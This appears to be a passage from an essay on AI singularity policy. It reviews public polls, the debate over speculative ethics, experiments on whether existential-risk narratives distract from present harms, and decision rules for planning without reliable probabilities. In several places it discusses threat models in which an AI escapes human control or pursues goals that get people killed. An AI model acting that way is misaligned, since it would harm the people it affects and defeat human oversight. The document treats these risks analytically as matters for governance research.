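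Similar questions give similar majorities, but the details vary. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% were "not sure", according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds, so some of those who called the pace about right may have had no firm opinion. The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, but YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66% a few months earlier.

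CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents generally wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to end. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, which American voters can't arrange by themselves.

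An October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found stronger support for restraint. Just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The question presented safety as the benefit of waiting but, as far as the published summary shows, did not mention the cures that a pause might delay. People might answer differently if the question mentioned both.

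Poll results on who should govern AI also depend on which overseers respondents can choose from. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, with AI companies fourth. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. None of the answers Fox reported was an international body. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only about the federal and state governments, and 52% preferred the federal government to take the lead. None of these results shows a settled public view about who should govern AI.

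The polls are evidence against the claim that the public has quietly accepted the present course. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be "very positive", 43% told Annenberg that the government had done too little. But people who give an opinion about speed have not consented to a policy. Consent requires a definite proposal, some understanding of what it involves and the power to refuse, and a telephone survey gives respondents none of these. The surveys also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, so they don't show what people in other countries think.

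A citizens' assembly can supply some of the information and debate that a poll lacks. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members question experts, debate for several days and then vote on recommendations. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change did this with 100 people from around the world. An assembly on superintelligence could consider a particular ban or safety rule, weighing the lives it might save against the cures it might delay. Its members could not consent for the billions of people who were not chosen, but they could tell governments what affected people would want once they understood the choice. A government that rejected their advice would at least have specific recommendations to respond to.

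## The objection that the event is too speculative for ethics and policy

Some philosophers would call a citizens' assembly on superintelligence a waste of time and money that could go to something else, since nobody knows whether superintelligence will ever exist. They object to speculative ethics, meaning ethical argument that starts from a merely possible technology and treats its consequences as already urgent.

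The best-known critique is *If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. He writes mainly about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and hopes that it would free people from the limits of their bodies and minds, but he also criticises Kurzweil's growth curves and a passage by Bostrom about AI.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

The arguments Nordmann has in mind move from a technology that might exist one day to a duty people have today. One of his examples is a treatment to stop ageing, which nobody has shown to be possible. If it ever existed, people would have to ask whether withholding it amounted to murder. Nordmann does not object to this, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, and so must support it however unlikely it is to succeed.

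People who want faster AI also treat a possibility as a fact when they count patients whom a superintelligence might cure as victims of anyone who asks for a delay.

People who extend a curve often drop the "if" from their forecast. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer links. Paralysed patients using such a link to spell out words had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean very different things. Adding the same number of bits every year gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 20 letters. Multiplying by twenty every four years gives 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters. Natural speech is much faster than the first figure and much slower than the second, so the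 forecast did not follow from the trend on either reading.

Writers can also drop the "if" from a speculative claim by making doubters prove their case. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that this treats uncertainty as though it made both outcomes equally likely. He says that people who want action on AI should have to show that the threat is real, just as people who want action on global warming do. He reads too much into the passage, since Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserves consideration. But he is right that nobody has ruled out countless other things either, so this can't be the reason for studying one of them. To satisfy the premise of Possibility, the event must have a real chance of happening.

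Some recent writing is more open to the criticism than Bostrom was. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On El Louadi's reading, both claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both rely on the same chain, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals that get people killed. If each link has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of about 51%. At 50% per link, it is 12.5%. Near-certainty about the outcome therefore requires near-certainty about every link. But even a 12.5% chance of losing its entire population would be enough to alarm a government.

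### Futures that are hard to judge

Nordmann also doubts that people can assess such futures at all. Judging whether an enhanced humanity would be better than the present one requires a standard, but people in that future may not share today's values, and an appeal to a fixed human nature is hard to defend. He thinks no one is in a position to tell even whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He would rather ask why people today should accept a particular promise about the future than what the future will bring.

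This is a good objection to part of the debate about a singularity. Nobody can say much about whether a civilisation of merged people and machines would be a good one, and Vinge's horizon makes this harder. But a government doesn't have to settle that question to care whether its citizens will survive, have an income or be able to vote out their rulers, because people already have standards for judging those things.

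### Scarce attention

Even a well-posed question about the future takes time away from present problems. Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource and thinks the debate about enhancement wasted it, while technologies that already worked got too little scrutiny. His main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on. The electrodes can also change a patient's mood, which raises the question of who should control the switch. He thinks this question needed ethicists' attention more than imaginary thought-controlled machines did.

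*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) restated the complaint as one about the research that speculative work displaces. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the field had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip found that most of this work had run too far ahead of the science. Some ethicists defended it by arguing that raising an irrelevant worry is better than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores what else the ethicists could have been studying.

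Critics also point out that ethicists lend a technology credibility by discussing it, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for these discussions. The same suspicion arises with AI because some companies that warn about superintelligence are also trying to build it.

Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics has always used hypothetical cases, and they don't want to ban speculation. They ask for more discussion of the "quality of promises". That discussion could start with the difference between what the laws of physics allow and what engineers can build.

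Nordmann's critique applies less well to a singularity. Ethicists could study the first few brain implants before millions of people had them, but an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) describes a general dilemma in which ethicists who start too early have to guess, while those who start too late may no longer be able to change anything. Nordmann's advice helps ethicists avoid guessing, but it doesn't help them avoid starting too late.

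The evidence has also changed. Nordmann thinks the public debate about global warming was sound because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it. He adds that one way to recognise a reasonable extrapolation is to check whether someone is already funding research based on it. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so by Nordmann's test that goal deserves scrutiny now. An intelligence explosion is a further step, and it depends on returns to research that nobody has measured well.

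### Importance as well as likelihood

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, and that a very unlikely event can deserve preparation if the harm would be severe enough. Keeping ethics away from speculative scenarios, in her view, would leave scientific progress without guidance. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, takes up her point that a pressing present problem can itself distract from a more important future one, giving the example that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

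However, a danger's importance is not quite enough to justify more attention, because the attention also has to do some good. The thousandth paper on an enormous danger may achieve less than the first paper on a modest one. Nordmann's example is strongest on this point, because patients already had electrodes in their brains and few ethicists were studying the consequences. A little more work might have helped those patients a lot.

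*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) applies an argument like Roache's to AI. It responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real rate was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk: the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights.

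With a bar that low, anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and says people have to rely on experts to filter such claims. He adds that the worry doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. His rule is a good reason to study the danger but a weaker reason for drastic action, because such action can also do great harm. For example, a worldwide ban that delayed cures for decades would be a terrible mistake if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

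The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in a later chapter. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that someone first works out what kind of knowledge each imagined future rests on. For example, an account of an intelligence explosion combines measurements (such as rising benchmark scores), extrapolations, and assumptions (such as constant returns to research). Separating these makes it easier to see which parts more evidence could test. Grunwald calls this approach explorative philosophy and insists that it is not applied ethics, so nobody should mistake its results for practical advice.

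Much of the research on intelligence explosions is exploratory. Tadepalli's model is a poor guide to how likely an explosion is, but it shows that the likelihood depends heavily on how fast AI becomes more efficient, which researchers can measure. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* similarly argues that speculative work in medicine can identify research questions and prepare concepts before a technology arrives.

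De Jong thinks the type of ethics should depend on how mature the technology is. When a technology is little more than a promise, she recommends asking who is making the promise, what they assume and who would have to live with the results. Studying the consequences in detail becomes more useful as the technology matures. AI is at both stages. Researchers can directly study the effects of coding agents, which are in daily use, but superintelligence is still a plan, so questions about the people planning it are more likely to get reliable answers than questions about what it would do.

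### Floridi's forecast and his priorities

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared belief in the singularity to a religion and called it "irresponsibly distracting". He described it as a preoccupation of people in rich societies who forget about famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. He also criticized the "AItheists", who believe that computers can never think and conclude that there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thought that digital technology was transforming the world by outperforming people at more and more tasks, while remaining no cleverer than a toaster.

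His charge combines a forecast about AI with a claim about priorities. The forecast was that "true AI", meaning machines like HAL 9000 or C-3PO, was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He concluded that concern about superintelligence was laughable. He also offered to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, before 16 July 2018, but none did.

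Floridi won his bet, but his wider forecast now looks less plausible. Superintelligence has not arrived, and he could still be right that it never will. But he dismissed it because nobody knew where to start, and people now know how to start building machines that can do a researcher's work. AI agents at OpenAI now complete many short research tasks without help.

Floridi compares the best digital technology to a dishwasher, which cleans plates well without thinking about them, so he might answer that these systems still don't understand anything. But Good's loop requires machines that are good at designing better machines, whether or not they understand what they are doing. Machines that kept doing this would be worth watching, so that answer wouldn't support his conclusion.

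In a later essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light. As evidence that the reality is trivial, he cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because users had taught it to repeat Nazi propaganda. One failed chatbot was weak evidence about what engineers would build ten years later. His advice to turn on the light is sound, but it supports the conclusion he rejects, because a government can follow it by paying people to measure what AI can do and to watch for signs of an intelligence explosion.

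The claim about priorities doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone might give a singularity-type event a 20% chance in the next twenty years and still think that the next million dollars would do more good as food aid. Showing this would require comparing what the money would achieve in each use, which Floridi doesn't attempt. The danger is also no smaller because the people who worry about it are rich. A family without clean water has less time to think about extinction than a philosopher at Oxford, but it would not be any safer. Floridi's remark is more persuasive as a warning that if people in rich countries decide which problems count as humanity's, they may well choose the ones that could hurt them.

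### Testing the distraction claim

Whether talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms is a factual question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

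In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be, and those in the third answered all three questions.

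People who read headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing such threats. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
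| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, since with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was clearly significant, and a rise is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

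Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but this does not show that there is none. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

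The experiments measured what people felt just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a government can't spend the same money or the same hour of debate on both. The experiments therefore leave open whether existential risk diverts budgets, legislative time, journalists' attention or researchers' careers from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their test of the distraction claim uses the ratings.

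Records of hearings and spending would be better evidence, but they could be misread too. Suppose a parliament holds ten days of hearings a year on AI, all on present harms. Fear of superintelligence then leads it to hold twenty days, eight of them on superintelligence. The share devoted to present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but they now get twelve days instead of ten. If the total had stayed at ten, a 60% share would have given them only six. To test for distraction, researchers would have to estimate how many days present harms would have received if nobody had raised superintelligence.

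Some evidence also suggests that stories about extinction are too weak to draw much attention away from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such stories have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find little in the stories that relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigners against present harms have less reason to worry about competition from extinction stories than Floridi supposed. But a story that doesn't move the public could still persuade a minister or a wealthy donor, who may have more influence over funding.

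### Telling foresight from idle speculation

Rueda distinguishes forecasting, which means predicting that something will happen and when, from foresight, which means considering what may happen so that people can influence it. Foresight can therefore be useful without a date, but the arguments above suggest that it must meet three conditions to be more than a story. Its proponents should state a mechanism, so that critics can check whether engineers could build the technology as well as whether physics allows it. There should be measurable precursors, as there were for global warming. Some decision that people face now should also depend on the conclusion.

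| Condition | Vinge's case in 1993 | The case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Machines that design better machines, along with vaguer routes such as networks that "wake up" | The same loop, in equations whose inputs researchers can estimate |
| Measurable precursors | Machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs, with no scale or threshold | AI's share of research work, the length of tasks it can do, its effect on research productivity |
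| Decision that depends on the answer | Whether to pay a few people to study the question | Whether to make companies report these figures, and what to do if they pass a set level |

Vinge's case partly meets the first condition. It does badly on the second, because nobody could have said in 1993 how much automation would count as a warning. On the third, Vinge thought the singularity might be impossible to prevent and was unsure which small early steps would help. His essay therefore gave governments good reason to fund a little research but almost no reason to pass a law.

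The case in 2026 is much stronger, mainly because of the precursors. One is the gain in research productivity from each point on Epoch's index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this gain at roughly 9%, below the 15% at which the feedback loop would sustain itself. A regulator could decide today what it would do if the gain reached 12%. The estimate is rough, and Ord shows mathematically that no short run of data can prove that an explosion has begun, but a rise in the gain could still be a useful warning.

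Some of what people write about a singularity in 2026 fails this test. A parliament that spent a session drafting property law for a society of digital minds would be doing what Nordmann complained about, since it cannot know what such a society would need and would lose little by waiting. The second condition can also be too strict, because some dangers give no measurable warning. If the mechanism is sound and the precaution is cheap, a government would be foolish to insist on a warning before acting.

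The reliability of the precursors also depends on who reports them. Much of the data on AI R&D automation comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may attract investors by appearing close to a breakthrough or avoid regulation by appearing far from one. Nordmann and Rip complained in 2009 that hardly anyone had an incentive to check the promises made for nanotechnology. A government that wants to use the companies' figures as a warning will need outside testers with enough access to their systems to verify the figures.

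## How to plan without a reliable probability

A government that hires outside testers has to pay them now to prepare for an event that may never come. The premise of Actionability is that steps taken beforehand would improve the outcome, but the government also needs some reason to think the improvement is worth the cost. That judgment seems to require the probability of the event, which nobody can estimate reliably. It also depends on other numbers, and people often disagree about those instead.

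### A break-even example

Suppose a singularity-type event would cause a country 1,000 units of harm. Preparing would cause 1 unit of harm and cut the harm from the event by a tenth, to 900. If the event has probability p, preparing prevents 100p units of harm on average, which is more than it causes whenever p is above 1%. A minister should therefore prepare if they think the event has a 2% chance, but not if they think it has a 0.5% chance.

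Most policies also have side effects that occur whether or not the event happens. Suppose the preparation protects hospitals and power stations against AI-run cyberattacks. It would also keep out ordinary criminals, a benefit that might be worth 0.6. The net cost is then 0.4 and the break-even probability falls to 0.4%, so both ministers should support the plan. If the preparation causes harm of 4, perhaps by delaying useful AI products, its full cost is 5. The break-even probability then rises to 5%, so both ministers should oppose it.

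In general, preparing pays when

p > (cost + side harms − side benefits) / (share of the loss avoided × size of the loss)

| Version of the preparation | Net cost | Loss avoided if the event happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| With a side benefit of 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4% |
| With side harms of 4 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Cuts the loss by half | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
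| Cuts the loss by a hundredth | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Cuts the loss by a hundredth, with side harms of 4 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

The break-even probability ranges from 0.2% to 50%, although the event is the same in every row. Two people who both put its chance at 3% can therefore disagree about whether to prepare if only one of them expects side harms. Two others who put it at 0.5% and 50% can agree on the version with a side benefit. When people argue about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, it helps to ask whether the answer would change what either side wants to do.

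A policy can also make the loss larger. *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with Jim Mitre published by his employer, the American research institution RAND, gives two examples. A crash programme to build human-level AI might keep the United States ahead but spur China to race. A moratorium might prevent an AI from escaping control but let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. If either policy increased the expected loss overall, no probability, however high, would justify it, and a higher probability would make it a worse idea.

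### Four ways to decide

The calculation above uses expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Expected value can still be useful if every serious estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. If estimates run from 0.5% to 50%, the version with a side benefit is worth adopting across the whole range, but whether to adopt the basic version depends on which estimate is right.

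The precautionary principle is meant for cases where science has not settled the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. But deciding whether a measure is cost-effective still requires estimating how much it would achieve and what it would cost. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the principle "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution is appropriate.

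A stricter version, called max-min, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 901 with preparation (the remaining loss of 900 plus the cost of 1) and 1,000 without it, so the government prepares. But under this rule it would also prepare at any cost below 100, even if the event had a one-in-a-billion chance. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that max-min is often too conservative. A cautious person doesn't need max-min either, since maximizing expected value can also lead to caution. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* makes this point about technology that might cause suffering indefinitely if it went wrong, and adds that too much caution could let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

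Robust decision-making means choosing a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures. One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between how a plan turns out and how the best plan for that future would have turned out. Suppose a country can pay 1 to prepare for an event that would otherwise cost it 100. Its regret is 1 if it prepares and the event doesn't happen, and 99 if it doesn't prepare and the event happens. A country that minimizes its maximum regret would therefore prepare. If preparing cost c, the two regrets would be c and 100 − c, so it would prepare at any price below 50.

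In a case this simple, neither rule avoids the need for a probability. Max-min gives the same answers as expected value if the event is treated as certain, and minimising the maximum regret gives the same answers as expected value if the event has a 50% chance. Someone who thinks 50% is far too high should be suspicious of a policy that depends on the regret rule alone.

Regret is more helpful when people can estimate some things but not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy. The method uses expected values for uncertain numbers inside each model, but does not assign probabilities to the rival models. It then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, which favours cutting emissions faster. Whitfill and Wu's two models of computing power lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence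 explosion, and planners could use a similar method to choose a policy without deciding how much to trust each model.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends a broader form of robust decision-making for AI. Analysts test a plan against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. A small version of the test, using the average gain from three of the plans above, looks like this:

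| Probability of the event | Side benefit of 0.6 | Basic plan | Side harms of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.3 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| 1% | +0.6 | 0 | −4 |
| 10% | +9.6 | +9 | +5 |

The plan with a side benefit does best in every row and loses little even when the event is very unlikely. A full test would also vary how well each plan works. It might show that even this plan fails if the protections are useless against advanced AI.

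The remaining approach is to keep options open, which sometimes means waiting. Suppose the country could wait for a warning, with no false alarms, and then buy the same preparation for 1. If a usable warning came before half of all such events, acting now would be better than waiting only if p were above about 2%. If a warning came before 90% of them, that threshold would be about 9%. If no warning came in time, it would still be 1%. So someone who expects an intelligence explosion to be sudden has more reason to act early than someone who thinks it equally likely but expects years of notice.

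Keeping options open can also require early spending. A government with no inspectors cannot start inspecting data centres at a month's notice, because training them takes time.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

When the stakes are enormous, expected value can favor acting on a claim that is almost certainly false, a well-known problem that philosophers illustrate with an example called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an astronomical reward tomorrow. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie. But if he gives it any fixed chance of being true, however small, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

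The break-even example has the same weakness. If someone raises the loss from 1,000 to a trillion, perhaps by counting everyone who might live over the next million years, the break-even probability falls from 1% to one in 100 billion. No one can tell whether the chance of a singularity is above or below that. It would also be unclear whether preparing is more likely to prevent the catastrophe or to cause it by accident, and with a threshold that low, even a very slight chance of causing it could reverse the answer.

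This objection applies when the case for a policy depends on multiplying a vast loss by a probability that nobody has evidence for. It does not apply to every small probability, since households sensibly insure against fires, which have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. An event with a stated mechanism, measurable precursors and a chance of a few per cent is much more like a house fire than the stranger's promise.

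However, the objection can still apply when the event has a plausible probability, because the policy may reduce that probability by only a tiny fraction. Suppose the United States values preventing one death at $10 million and counts only its own 340 million people. A programme that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of human extinction by a tenth would be worth its cost if that risk were above one in 340,000. If the programme cut the risk by only one part in 100,000, the risk would have to be above about 3%. An advocate who says "even a tiny reduction would be worth it" has to explain why the programme would reduce the risk at all.

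### Beneficial precaution

The legal scholar Edward Rubin takes the side-benefit approach to the singularity in *Beneficial Precaution* (2020). He asks what policymakers should do when technical specialists disagree and outsiders cannot judge who is right. If the sceptics are right, policymakers need not act. But if machines come to design, build and operate other machines, and society is unprepared, Rubin expects inequality to become extreme and much of the workforce to become unemployable. He thinks the resulting disruption would almost certainly destroy democracy.

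He bases his approach on climate change, which he says specialists disagreed about for about three decades. Governments could have spent that time on renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, which would have brought benefits even if the warnings were wrong. For the singularity, he recommends retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts and other fulfilling pursuits, and educating people for leisure as well as work. Each should bring immediate benefits, or at worst do little harm.

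Choosing policies with side benefits is a sensible way to get agreement between people who will never agree on a forecast. If the side benefits are as large as the cost, the break-even probability is zero, so even someone who thinks a singularity is impossible can support the policy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) similarly proposes starting with several "no-regret" steps.

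This approach has two weaknesses. The immediate benefits have to be real, and retraining schemes can waste money. More importantly, the measures with the largest side benefits may not be the ones that reduce the danger most. Retraining workers for service jobs would achieve little if machines soon did those jobs too, and arts funding would not help at all if people lost control of an AI. In the example, a measure that halves the loss but has no side benefit breaks even at a probability of 0.2%, lower than the 0.4% for a measure that cuts the loss by a tenth and has a side benefit of 0.6. Governments that considered only precautions with side benefits would overlook the first measure.

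### Freedom of Action

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (September 2026) proposes a strategy for the United States that relies mainly on keeping options open. It compares seven other strategies and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions, so committing to one too early or too late would close off the others. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, three of the seven assume that people and advanced AI can coexist: American dominance, joint development with China and others, and preparedness through informal cooperation. Three aim to prevent AI from becoming dangerous, or to survive it if prevention fails: a worldwide moratorium, deterrence backed by the threat of destroying foreign programmes, and hardened settlements for survivors. The seventh is acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product.

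Which of these is best depends on five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or protect civilisation in other ways |
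| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Cooperative limits are available | Only coercion could enforce limits |
| Can one actor gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for whoever can keep the lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press ahead while some hold back |

RAND proposes that the United States spend money on four things that would be useful under several of these strategies. It would invest in AI safety and in people's ability to keep control of their lives. It would build ways to see what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and to verify future agreements. It would overhaul its national security agencies, and it would give citizens, companies and officials better information and emergency plans. The first two follow the argument in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*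 (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) that human-AI coexistence and a stable security order depend on each other.

Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration, and that keeping other options open would require a lot of spending. Some options also conflict with each other. A country that builds the means to destroy other countries' AI programmes may find it harder to persuade those countries to develop AI jointly. A government that keeps its options open also needs a rule for when to choose one. AI companies will not wait while the government studies the five questions, so never choosing would in practice have the same effect as choosing acceleration.

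RAND's plan aims to secure American advantage as well as humanity's survival. A country with no leading AI company could use the same method, but it would have different options and far fewer of them.

### Planning up to the horizon

Vinge's idea of a horizon seems to make this kind of planning pointless. If nobody can foresee anything past a singularity, nobody can know whether preparing would make the result better or worse, so the share of the loss avoided in the example is meaningless.

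The objection is much stronger against planning for the aftermath of a singularity than against planning for the approach to it, the period when people still make the important decisions and today's models of the world still roughly work.

The period before the horizon includes the months when companies decide whether to run a more powerful system, when workers lose their jobs, and when a government might use AI to avoid oversight by the courts. Harm in that period matters even if we can't know what follows. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 units of loss would come before the horizon. Even if we ignore all later losses, preparing would still prevent 30 units of loss if the event happens, so it is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above about 3.3%.

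How humanity approaches a singularity also affects what happens afterward. To think this matters, a planner need only believe that things are more likely to go well if people are alive, informed and able to correct mistakes. Someone who denied that would have no reason to prefer that humanity survive until the singularity.

RAND has published two examples of planning without a reliable probability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, and on preserving as many long-term choices as possible, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, in which participants had to respond to AI advances that outpaced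 governance. It separates the preparations they thought necessary before such an event from the decisions that would matter most once it began.

Making detailed plans for the aftermath of a singularity is mostly a waste of time. The important exception is securing promises that may be obtainable only beforehand, such as a company's pledge to share a future windfall.

### Too early to know, too late to act

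The British writer David Collingridge described a more general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have planned its streets to limit traffic, but had little idea how many cars were coming. By 1960 it knew about the traffic, but people had bought houses that they could reach only by car.

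AI makes both halves of the Collingridge dilemma worse. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) describes policymakers who are unsure whether to act, how to act and which instruments to use, while AI systems change too fast for lasting rules. In an intelligence explosion, the time between learning enough and losing the power to act might be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Mengesha adds that people in nuclear safety and similar fields learned to coordinate over decades of practice. With AI, the stakes may be too high and the time too short to learn from repeated disasters.

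Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. Another partial answer, from Chan and colleagues, is for governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A legislature could, for example, pass a law now that allows a temporary pause only if certain measurements cross a set level.

The break-even example shows when such a trigger works. Suppose a pause would cost 50 and halve the loss, saving 500 if the event is coming. The pause is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%, so a government that believes the chance is 2% should not impose it. Now suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of cases where the event is coming and 10% of cases where it isn't. When the sign appears, the probability rises from 2% to about 14%, and the pause becomes worthwhile. If the sign instead appeared in 20% of cases where the event isn't coming, the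 probability would rise only to about 7.5%, and the government should still hold off.

Better measurement can therefore justify a policy even if the event's overall likelihood stays the same. But a trigger that goes off too often wastes money. Mengesha warns that false alarms also destroy credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already include triggers that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Mengesha objects that these triggers are largely internal to each company, so in a crisis no company would know how the others intended to respond. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state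 what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act, which would make its promise harder to break. Someone would still have to decide whether a trigger had been met.

### Which measures to take now

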